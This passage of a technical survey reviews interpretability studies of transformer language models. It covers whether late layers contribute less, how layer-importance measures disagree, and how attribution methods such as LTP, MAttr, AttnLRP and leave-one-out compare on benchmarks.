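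Skipping a layer in the first half disturbed later layers much more than skipping one in the second half. This result is related to the one for relative norms, because when a layer's vector is short compared with the stream, later layers receive almost the same input whether or not that layer runs.

To isolate a layer's effect on future tokens, the researchers picked a position in the text, skipped the layer only up to that position, and measured only the later positions. Any effect then had to travel through attention. Apart from a few at the very top, layers in the second half had hardly any effect on later layers' vectors at those positions. They also changed the predictions there much less than early layers did.

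The architecture partly forces this result, since late layers have few attention sublayers above them. But a layer just past the middle of this model still has more than 30 above it, so the architecture doesn't explain a drop there.

But when the researchers included the current prediction, skipping a late layer changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping an early one. The late layers therefore seem to be important for the current prediction, but mostly without relying on one another's outputs.

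The logit lens gave similar results. This method applies the final normalization and the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the model ended there. Its predictions moved steadily towards the model's final prediction from about the middle of the network.

### Maximum or mean, and probability, logit or loss

The result for current predictions depends partly on using the maximum effect across positions. Suppose that skipping layer X changes the prediction by 0.5 at each of 1,000 positions, while skipping layer Y changes it at only one of them, also by 0.5. Both layers have a maximum effect of 0.5, but X's mean effect is 1,000 times as large.

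Csordás and colleagues chose the maximum because the model might use some late layers only rarely, when a problem requires a long computation. If even the largest change at future positions is small, then no future position in the sample depended much on the late layers. A large maximum is weaker evidence, because it shows only that a late layer mattered for at least one current prediction, not that it matters as often as an early layer.

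Studies that report averages have found smaller effects. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) deleted one layer at a time and found that the first was crucial for perplexity, but deleting any other made almost no difference. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones, and the altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. These studies used different models and texts, so the choice between mean and maximum is only one possible reason for the contrast.

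The output measure matters too. Csordás and colleagues used $\|y - \bar y\|$, the length of the difference between the two vectors of output probabilities, because it gave clearer plots than a more standard measure. Other studies use logits or the loss, the negative logarithm of the right token's probability.

| Original probability | Fall in logit | Fall in probability | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
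| 99% | 0.5 | 0.6 points | 0.006 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 12.2 points | 0.28 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.4 points | 0.50 |

The logit responds equally in all three cases. Probability responds mainly when the model's prediction is uncertain, and loss responds most when the model gives the right token a low probability. Taking the maximum change in probability therefore tends to select the most uncertain predictions in the sample, where a small push from almost any layer noticeably changes the probability. This may partly explain why early and late layers looked equally important.

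### Removing one layer's vector from another layer's input

Skipping a layer is a propagated intervention, because it changes the output of every later layer, and those changes feed into the layers that follow. Csordás and colleagues also used a local intervention, which removes layer $s$'s output vector from the input of a single later layer $l$ and recomputes only that layer. This is the first step of a path patch from $s$ to $l$, with zero replacing $s$'s output vector.

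The two interventions can give opposite results. Suppose layer 10 retrieves a fact, layer 20 rewrites it in another form, and layer 30 reads only the rewritten version. Skipping layer 10 changes layer 30's output, but removing layer 10's vector from layer 30's input does not.

Suppose instead that layer 20 erases layer 10's vector. Skipping layer 10 has no effect on layer 30, because the erasing vector disappears along with the vector it cancelled. The local intervention changes layer 30's input, because it removes layer 10's vector but leaves the erasing vector behind.

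In Llama 3.1 70B, the local version picked out particular pairs of layers, not always close together, in which the later layer builds directly on the earlier one. When the researchers looked only at future tokens, a few isolated pairs remained, as we would expect from mechanisms such as induction heads. The paper's formula subtracts $h_s$, the whole stream entering layer $s$, but its text describes removing only the layer's contribution.

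Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, define the subtracted vector explicitly as $c_s = h_{s+1} - h_s$. They studied Qwen3-8B-Base as it generated answers to ten GSM8K problems, using four interventions:

- skipping a layer throughout;
- skipping it only while the model processed the prompt;
- subtracting $c_s$ from a later layer's input at every position;
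- making the same subtraction only at generated tokens.

In all four, the middle layers tended to cause the largest disturbances. The researchers take this as support for their view that these layers turn information about particular words into abstract rules. The disturbances alone don't show this, because a layer can disturb later ones just by writing a long vector.

Their probing experiment is more direct evidence. They trained classifiers on each layer's output vector to recognize patterns such as ABBA ("cat dog dog cat"). They then tested the classifiers on the same patterns made of different words ("oil pig pig oil"). The classifiers transferred best in the middle layers. This shows that those layers' output vectors contain information about the pattern, but it doesn't show that later layers use it.

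### How long the input tokens matter

Csordás and colleagues also made two kinds of map for individual prompts, both scoring each token position at each layer. One uses integrated gradients for the answer tokens. The other uses residual erasure, which replaces the stream at one position and layer with an average stream from many examples, then records the largest resulting change in the output probabilities among the answer tokens.

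For a basic arithmetic problem, both maps showed the tokens mattering about equally until the middle of the network and very little afterwards. If the model computed the first steps in early layers and fed the results into later layers, the tokens for later steps should have stayed important for longer, but they did not. The maps for a question that required combining two facts were less clear, but they also showed no sign of useful computation in the second half of the network.

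The integrated-gradients maps are useful mainly as a check on the erasure maps. Like other replacements, erasure can put the model in an unusual state, which could have caused the sharp change halfway. Integrated gradients doesn't make this replacement, and its maps show a similar change.

Both maps show how long the information held at a token's position remains useful, which supports the finding about future tokens. Neither map scores a layer's own output vector or shows how much a late layer adds to the prediction at its own position.

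### Harder problems and deeper models

To test whether harder problems use more layers, the researchers calculated a depth score,

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l} ,$$

where $e_l$ is layer $l$'s importance. This is an average layer number, weighted by importance, so it rises when later layers matter more. The score didn't increase with the difficulty of competition maths problems or with the number of facts that a question required the model to combine. The tests used 20 examples at each level. Because the reported scores measure importance by effects on future tokens, they would miss any extra work that late layers did on the current prediction.

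Csordás and colleagues also trained a linear map from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of the 14B version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. This suggests the larger model spreads much the same computation over more layers, although the test covered only one pair of models.

Extra depth still seems to help, since depth predicted better performance across 132 open models even after the researchers controlled for width. The halfway pattern is also not inevitable. Small models that the researchers trained from scratch on arithmetic used deeper layers for later steps, and the effect was stronger in MoEUT, a design that applies the same layers repeatedly. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic made little difference.

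### Do late layers contribute less?

For Llama 3.1 70B, the answer depends on what we count as a contribution.

| Measure | Second half compared with first half |
|---|---|
| Vector length relative to the stream | Smaller, except in the last few layers |
| Largest effect on later layers | Smaller |
| Largest effect on future predictions | Much smaller |
| Largest effect on any prediction, including the current one | About the same |

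The evidence that late layers contribute less is strongest for future tokens. The maximum is a strict test here, and the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern. So did the instruction-tuned 70B model, although all its layers affected future predictions somewhat more. The claim doesn't hold for the current prediction, at least by the researchers' measure.

Results from the Qwen 3 models support a similar reading. The pattern for future tokens was weaker in the 8B and 14B models but still present. In the 32B model, late layers had larger relative norms than early ones, so the claim about vector length does not hold there, but the late layers still had little effect on future predictions. Its early layers seemed to process each position largely independently, until a single layer combined information from many positions at once.

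Csordás and colleagues say the second half of these models appears wasteful, because many tasks depend more on getting the top few tokens right than on matching the exact probability distribution. But the second half still refines the current prediction, and the experiments don't show that the model could do without that refinement.

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) estimates how many statistically distinguishable states the stream passes through, based on how similar the stream is at different layers. A count well below the number of layers means that successive updates are correlated. The paper warns against a similar inference, that such a count shows the model uses only a few of its layers.

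### The layer-horizon proposal

Alternatively, late layers may depend mainly on the outputs of the layers just before them, because the residual stream grows until earlier outputs make up too small a share of it to matter.

The effective layer horizon is the smallest number $k$ for which the model performs about as well as it normally does when each layer receives only the outputs of the previous $k$ layers. If the horizon were short, late layers would build on intermediate ones, and the model couldn't rely on short paths directly from the embeddings to a late layer. This would be evidence against the view that residual networks are collections of relatively shallow paths.

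In an early test on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the loss fell smoothly from nearly 9 to its normal value of about 3.1 as the horizon increased. It fell fastest between horizons of 10 and 25, so the model needed much more than the last few layers. This is consistent with the growth rate of 4.5% per layer given earlier for this model. At that rate, the stream from 25 layers earlier is still a third as long as the current one.

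This test is confounded because longer horizons also restrict fewer layers. A horizon of 25 doesn't restrict the first 25 layers at all, which partly explains why the loss recovers. A better test would compare horizons of up to 20 and restrict only the layers from 20 onward, so that every setting affects the same layers. It could also replace the older vectors with vectors from other prompts, which would avoid much of the rescaling that deletion causes.

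In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping one of the layers just before the late layers has little effect on them, which is evidence against a short horizon in that model. The late layers seem to depend more on the outputs of the first half of the model than on those of the few layers just before them. This isn't conclusive, because Csordás and colleagues removed one layer at a time, and several recent layers could matter together even if none matters alone.

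### Gradient size, fine-tuning change and ablation

Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, compare three scores that researchers use to rank layers. Write $\theta_l$ for the layer's weights, $\theta_l^*$ for its weights after fine-tuning on a task, and $\mathcal L$ for the loss:

$$G_l = \mathbb E\,\|\nabla_{\theta_l}\mathcal L\|, \qquad F_l = \|\theta_l^* - \theta_l\|, \qquad N_l = \mathcal L_{\text{without } l} - \mathcal L .$$

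The three measures for each layer are the average size of the gradient, how far fine-tuning moves the weights, and the rise in loss when the model bypasses the layer.

The first two scores concern the layer's weights, and only the third tests the effect of its output vector. The gradient used here measures how the loss responds to a change in the weight matrices that produce the layer's output, whereas the gradients discussed earlier measured how the logit responds to a change in the output itself.

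Abbes and colleagues argue that these are three different quantities rather than three noisy estimates of one. For example, two layers can each have one weight, $\theta = 4$, with gradient $g = 1$, but differ in curvature, $H$, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weight moves. If the loss is quadratic, fine-tuning moves the weight by $g/H$, and setting the weight to zero changes the loss by $-g\theta + \tfrac12 H\theta^2$.

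| | Curvature | Gradient size | Fine-tuning change | Rise in loss after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Layer Q | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 28 |

The layers rank equally by gradient, but P ranks first by fine-tuning and Q ranks first by ablation. When a layer has high curvature, removing it increases the loss more, but fine-tuning also moves it less.

The researchers then measured the disagreement on ten tasks. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of changing all the weights. The rank correlation between fine-tuning change and ablation averaged −0.39 across eight Qwen3 and Llama models with up to 14 billion parameters. It ranged from −0.74 in Llama-3.2-1B to −0.06 in Qwen3-14B. Ablation tended to rank early layers highest, while fine-tuning changed late layers most. Across the transformers, gradient size correlated with ablation at +0.47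 on average and with fine-tuning change at −0.66.

The first layer accounted for 62% of the total ablation effect on average, but leaving it out only moved the average correlation across the eight models to −0.35. The correlations also stayed negative when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA.

The definitions allow the scores to disagree, but how much they do depends on the model. The correlation was close to zero in Qwen3-32B (+0.07) and Llama-3.1-70B (+0.01). It was +0.15 for the MLPs alone in Qwen3-8B, and the correlation averaged +0.24 in four Mamba models, which use a recurrent mechanism instead of attention.

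Differences in gradient size between layers may partly reflect the layers' positions. *CascadeFormer* (2026) reports that gradient norms in a standard transformer fell roughly linearly with depth during training. The decline closely matched the paper's prediction from gradient fan-in, the amount of gradient signal that reaches a layer through the network above it. An early layer can therefore have a large gradient partly because more of the network lies above it.

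### Tasks and scoring methods

Even with a single measure, the ranking of layers can change with how the model is tested. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Only the earliest layers mattered much when the researchers scored the likelihood of the given answers, but removing middle and late layers also caused substantial drops in performance when the model had to generate its answer.

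They found differences between tasks as well:

| Task and model | Scoring | Where removal lowered accuracy most |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a plausible continuation, Llama-3.1-8B | Likelihood | Early layers, by up to 0.3 |
| Multiple-choice maths, Llama-3.1-8B | Likelihood | Early layers, by up to 0.06, with losses continuing into the middle |
| Looking up a stored pair, Llama-3.1-8B | Likelihood | The first few layers, by up to 0.8 |
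| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | Generation | Particular layers including 6, 23 and 35, by more than 0.5 in the worst cases |

Removing certain single heads from layer 35, the last layer of Qwen3-8B, lowered accuracy by about 0.6. The researchers conclude that knowledge and retrieval rely on early layers, while reasoning relies heavily on deeper ones. However, the GSM8K test differs from the other three in both task and scoring method, so the table can't separate the effects of these two differences. The MMLU comparison is cleaner because only the scoring changes.

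Generation can also magnify small damage. Suppose removing a layer spoils 0.5% of tokens, and one wrong token ruins a solution. Scoring the likelihood of a short answer would barely detect the damage, but only 37% of 200-token solutions would remain correct. A large drop on GSM8K therefore doesn't necessarily mean the layer performs a reasoning step.

This may also explain why late layers can matter so much in generation even though they had so little effect on future tokens in Llama 3.1 70B. Csordás and colleagues ran the same fixed text with and without each layer, so a late layer could influence later positions only through attention. When a model writes its own text, late layers can also affect future tokens by helping determine each token, which the model then reads at every later step.

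## Tests of whether attribution scores predict behaviour

Attribution methods can score the same component very differently. To choose between methods, researchers compare the scores with an answer they already know, or change the highest-scoring components and measure the effect on the prediction. Checking that the scores add up to the logit doesn't help much, because many different sets of scores have the same sum.

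### Finding the subject of a verb

An English verb has to agree with its subject, so a method that explains why a model chose "are" over "is" should give the subject a high score. Arras and colleagues used about 29,000 natural sentences to test this. They attributed the logit difference between the verb form the model predicted and the opposite form, kept only correct predictions, and used a parser to find the subject. They then calculated four scores:

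- The pointing game is the share of sentences in which the subject is among the two top-ranked tokens.
- Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the subject's rank, so a subject in second place scores 0.5.
- Relevance mass accuracy is the share of all positive credit that goes to the subject.
- Per-token accuracy is the share of tokens with the expected sign, which is positive for the subject and zero or negative for every other token.

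The mean reciprocal ranks were as follows.

| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| LRP | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gradient times input | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Random scores | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

ALTI-Logit did best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP did best on Llama, and Arras and colleagues couldn't explain why. In a few examples from Llama-3.2-1B, ALTI-Logit gave a high score to the marker that opens every text. This may be part of the reason, since it pushes the subject down the ranking. AttnLRP also beat LRP on two BERT models, but the researchers did not adapt ALTI-Logit to those models.

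Per-token accuracy gave almost the opposite result. Gradient times input scored highest on every model, although on GPT-2 and Llama it was hardly better than chance at finding the subject. ALTI-Logit, LRP and AttnLRP all scored below 0.50, the accuracy expected from random signs. Arras and colleagues conclude that the assumption behind per-token accuracy is wrong, because a token other than the subject can reasonably get positive credit.

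The known answers can also be wrong. In an earlier version of this test, Ferrando and colleagues treated the first subject in the sentence as the right answer, even when it belonged to another verb. They reported a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small, compared with 0.81 in the corrected test. Even a correct answer shows only which word the verb must agree with. In "these keys are", the model could get the plural from "these", and a method that correctly identified "these" as the source would score lower on the test.

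### Removing or keeping the top-ranked tokens

A masking test doesn't need known answers. Jantsch and colleagues rank the input tokens, replace the embeddings of the top-ranked ones with zeros, and measure the probability of the correct next token, repeating this for larger and larger sets of tokens. The area under the resulting curve is the disruption score, which is low if the top-ranked tokens were important. The recovery score comes from the reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked tokens and zeros out the rest, so higher is better. The total score is recovery minus disruption.

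They compared methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using factual statements, questions about a passage, and film reviews.

| Method | Facts | Passages | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Average attention weight | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
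| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Jantsch and colleagues' own method, Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), had the highest total on all three tasks. But the average attention weight came close on the passages, where the answer usually depends on a single phrase. The gap was much larger on the reviews, where many words express the sentiment.

LTP wasn't the best method on every model. DePass did better on the factual statements in Qwen3-4B (20.5 against 15.8), and the average attention weight did better on the reviews in Llama-2-7B (31.9 against 26.3).

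### The same test for heads and neurons

In a separate test, Jantsch and colleagues removed or kept the top-ranked attention heads and MLP neurons instead of tokens. These are the totals for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the factual statements and the name-completion task.

| Ranking | Facts | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 123.5 | 86.9 |
| Heads by size of activation | 92.8 | 92.9 |
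| Attribution patching | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Length of the contribution | 67.2 | 65.0 |
| Gradient | 27.3 | 31.0 |
| Random | 7.8 | 5.7 |

A total can exceed 100 because some components lower the probability of the correct answer, so leaving them out can make the answer more likely than it was in the full model. On the name task, keeping only LTP's top-ranked components raised the probability above 140% of its original value. The probability fell again as the researchers restored components that lower it, and this fall reduced LTP's total. LTP therefore found a small effective set of components earlier than its total suggests.

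Disruption scores did little to distinguish the methods. On the name task, the gradient, attribution patching and LTP all scored 0.00, the best possible. But the gradient's recovery score was 31.0, barely above the 27.5 of a random ranking. Removing a few vital components can break a model even if they have little to do with the task, so a good disruption score alone is weak evidence that a ranking is good.

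On the name task in Qwen3-4B, ranking heads simply by the size of their activations did surprisingly well, scoring 82.5 to LTP's 54.9. In Qwen2.5-32B, LTP did better, scoring 126.9 to 76.4.

LTP's settings mattered even more than the choice of method. LTP splits the credit in each MLP between the content and the gate that controls it, and changing only this split moved LTP's total on the name task in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 45 to 153. The default split gave 88.

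Setting components to zero may put the model in an unusual state, so Jantsch and colleagues also compared LTP's scores with patching on 200 name-completion prompts. Across all 1,024 heads, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation was only 0.39 because about 900 heads had almost no effect, so their order was close to arbitrary. Among the remaining heads, the rank correlation was 0.91.

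If patching is the standard, the main reason to use LTP instead is speed. On the passage questions, LTP took 129 seconds and patching took about an hour and a half.

### Testing a circuit against the full model

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests circuits, or sets of components that supposedly produce a behaviour. The benchmark pairs each prompt with another that has a different answer, then keeps the $k$ top-ranked components and gives all the others their values from the second prompt.

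Let $m(k)$ be the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the other answer, and let $n$ be the number of components. The circuit's faithfulness, averaged over prompts, is

$$F(k) = \frac{m(k) - m(0)}{m(n) - m(0)} .$$

$F$ is 0 when the circuit is empty and 1 when it is the whole model. The benchmark's main score, CPR, is the area under $F$ as the circuit grows from 0.1% to 100% of the components.

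Arora and colleagues point out two problems with CPR. First, most of the area comes from large circuits. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because faithfulness rises from about 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it. Second, faithfulness has no upper limit, so a circuit can get a very high score by separating the two answers far more than the full model does.

The second problem affects how to read their main result. Their method, MAttr, led the benchmark's public leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Because the score is an area over an interval of length 1, a score of 5.6 means an average faithfulness of 5.6. These circuits therefore exaggerate the model's preference for the right answer instead of reproducing it.

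MAttr learns its scores by gradient descent. It repeatedly picks a random circuit size, partly replaces the lower-scoring components with their values from the other prompt, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. On the benchmark's public test set, it did significantly better than all the other methods in the study, including gradient times input, integrated gradients, AttnLRP, replacing one component at a time, and two older methods that also learn which components to keep.

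To correct for the problems with CPR, the researchers added a score called compactness, which measures how often the circuit still prefers the right answer. The score is averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more weight. MAttr had less of an advantage on compactness, with integrated gradients close behind or slightly ahead, depending on the type of component. A version of MAttr trained more on small circuits beat integrated gradients on compactness but scored somewhat lower on CPR than the original version. The two older learned methods, when trained for a single circuit size, scored high on CPR but lower than gradient times input on compactness.

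The methods gave fairly similar results for attention heads, but the weaker gradient methods ranked whole MLP blocks very differently from MAttr. The stronger methods, including AttnLRP and one-at-a-time replacement, came closer to MAttr's rankings. An MLP block is half of a layer, so gradient scores that work for heads may still be unreliable for layers.

### Where relevance propagation departs from leave-one-out

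Another common reference is the leave-one-out score, which is the change in the output when we remove one token:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}) .$$

In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested how well faster methods approximate leave-one-out. They fine-tuned BERT-base to classify sentiment in the SST and IMDB datasets, and removed tokens by masking them from attention.

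The researchers also removed tokens cumulatively, starting with either the most relevant token (MoRF) or the least relevant (LeRF). If the ranking is good, the output curve falls quickly for MoRF and slowly for LeRF, so they summarized each curve with one number and reported the difference, $\Delta = \mathrm{LeRF} - \mathrm{MoRF}$.

| Method | SST: correlation with LOO | SST: Δ | IMDB: correlation with LOO | IMDB: Δ |
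|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| LRP, attention held constant | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, LRP with constant attention weights matched leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did. You et al. therefore suspect that AttnLRP's rule for the softmax is a major source of error. The rule approximates the softmax with a straight line around its current inputs, which can be badly wrong when removing a token changes those inputs a lot. Switching to constant attention in one layer at a time helped most in the middle and later layers. On IMDB, the two methods were almost tied.

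AttnLRP's weaker match with leave-one-out shows only that it is a worse substitute for removing one token, not that it is worse in general. It had the higher Δ on SST, and it was better than LRP at finding verb subjects in the same BERT architecture.

Both versions of LRP also scored higher on Δ than leave-one-out, by a wide margin on IMDB. Redundant words could explain this. Suppose a review contains "great" and "superb", and either one alone adds 10 to the output, but both together also add only 10. The word "quite" adds 1. Leave-one-out scores "great" and "superb" 0 each and "quite" 1, so a cumulative test removes "quite" first. If another method scored "great" and "superb" 5 each, the test would remove them first, and the output would fall much faster.

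You and colleagues also tested the earlier point that two ways of computing the same function can get different relevance scores. They built two small image classifiers that had identical weights and outputs but multiplied the attention matrices in a different order. The AttnLRP scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so consistent scores can still be poor predictions of what removal would do.

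Integrated gradients is complete, meaning its scores add up correctly, but this doesn't guarantee good predictions either. Arora and colleagues cite a theorem that Bilodeau and colleagues published in 2024 about methods that, like integrated gradients, are both complete and linear (the scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of each model's scores). It shows that such methods can fail to beat random guessing when researchers use them to infer how a model would respond to local changes in its input.

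### Consistency and specificity of circuits

Even if removing a circuit damages performance on a task, the circuit may not be specific to that task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks and five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They used the attribution methods EAP-IG, based on integrated gradients, and RelP, based on relevance propagation.

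For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the top 10% of components. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of the prompts. They then measured three things on the basis of these circuits:

- Reuse is the average share of a single prompt's components that belong to the task's circuit.
- Necessity is the extra accuracy lost when they remove the circuit instead of a random set with the same number and types of components, as a share of the model's original accuracy.
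- The specificity gap is the accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit minus the average loss from removing the other tasks' circuits.

The results depended strongly on the size of the components.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
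| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were consistent from prompt to prompt, and for most tasks removing them did more damage than removing random components. But removing another task's circuit did nearly as much damage. Neuron circuits were much more task-specific but shared few neurons across prompts. For Boolean logic, the circuits of heads and blocks had high reuse but low necessity, so high reuse doesn't guarantee that a circuit is necessary.

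In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. A layer's MLP may therefore score high because the model needs it for almost everything, not because it does something specific to that prompt.

This complicates a finding by Arora and colleagues, who showed that MAttr's rankings often transfer between related tasks, such as different kinds of arithmetic. They took this as evidence that the method generalizes. The rankings may transfer because the tasks share a mechanism, or because the rankings select components that most tasks need. Testing the rankings on unrelated tasks as well would help to distinguish these explanations.

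The choice of attribution method affected which components were in a circuit more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in at least one. For heads and MLP blocks, the average overlap was 0.23 between the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task, and 0.56 between the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. Two methods can therefore both find components whose removal harms the model's performance, yet give quite different accounts of how the model does the task.

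### What these tests can settle

Methods that approximate masking have an advantage in masking tests. MAttr is the clearest example, because it learns its scores by making almost the same replacements that the benchmark later uses to test them. This is a sensible way to find components that preserve an answer, but MAttr's high benchmark score doesn't show that it measures each component's contribution to the original computation better than other methods.

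A masking test on layers measures something close to their total effect, so direct logit attribution will usually do badly on early layers. Its scores can still be accurate measures of how much each layer's own vector added to the logit.

Whole-path scores include indirect effects, so they will often predict the effect of removing a layer better than direct scores do, but not always. In the introduction's toy model, removing layer A lowers the output by 7 and removing layer B lowers it by 8. The direct scores, 3 for A and 8 for B, rank the layers in the same order as removal does. The whole-path scores, 9 for A and 8 for B, rank them in the opposite order, although they correctly describe the original run.

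The replacement value can also change the result. As in the earlier example of the capitals of France and Italy, using values from a similar prompt can hide components that zeros would reveal. Jantsch and colleagues use zeros in their main tests, while Arora and colleagues use values from a second prompt, so their scores aren't comparable.

There is little evidence about how much comparisons of attribution methods depend on whether components are set to zero or replaced with their average outputs. Li and Subramani set components to zero in their main experiments, and their conclusions held when they used average outputs instead. But they were testing the consistency and specificity of circuits, not which attribution method was best.

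A test of token scores can't validate layer scores. ALTI-Logit identified the subject very well in GPT-2, but the credit it gives to a layer's attention is just direct logit attribution. It succeeds with tokens because it tracks how information mixes across layers, and this tracking doesn't affect its layer totals. Jantsch and colleagues' experiments also show that results on token and component tests can diverge. Sending credit only through content gave LTP a token score of 27 on the film reviews, compared with 38 for the default setting. The same change reduced its component score on the name task from 88 to 30.

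None of these five studies compares a per-vector layer score with a whole-pathway layer score on the same task. Jantsch and colleagues come closest by comparing the lengths of components' contributions with LTP, but they rank heads and neurons, not layers, and leave out direct logit attribution. Arora and colleagues rank whole MLP blocks but include no per-vector method. The Hydra study compared direct logit attribution with ablation for every sublayer but had no whole-pathway score.

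A fair comparison would compute the direct score and the path total for every layer, using the same prompts and the same logit difference. It would then measure the effect of changing each layer's output vector only on the direct path to the logits, and the effect of changing it everywhere. Direct logit attribution should predict the first effect well, at least when the final normalization barely changes. These studies don't test how well path totals predict the second effect, or whether they predict it better than direct scores do.
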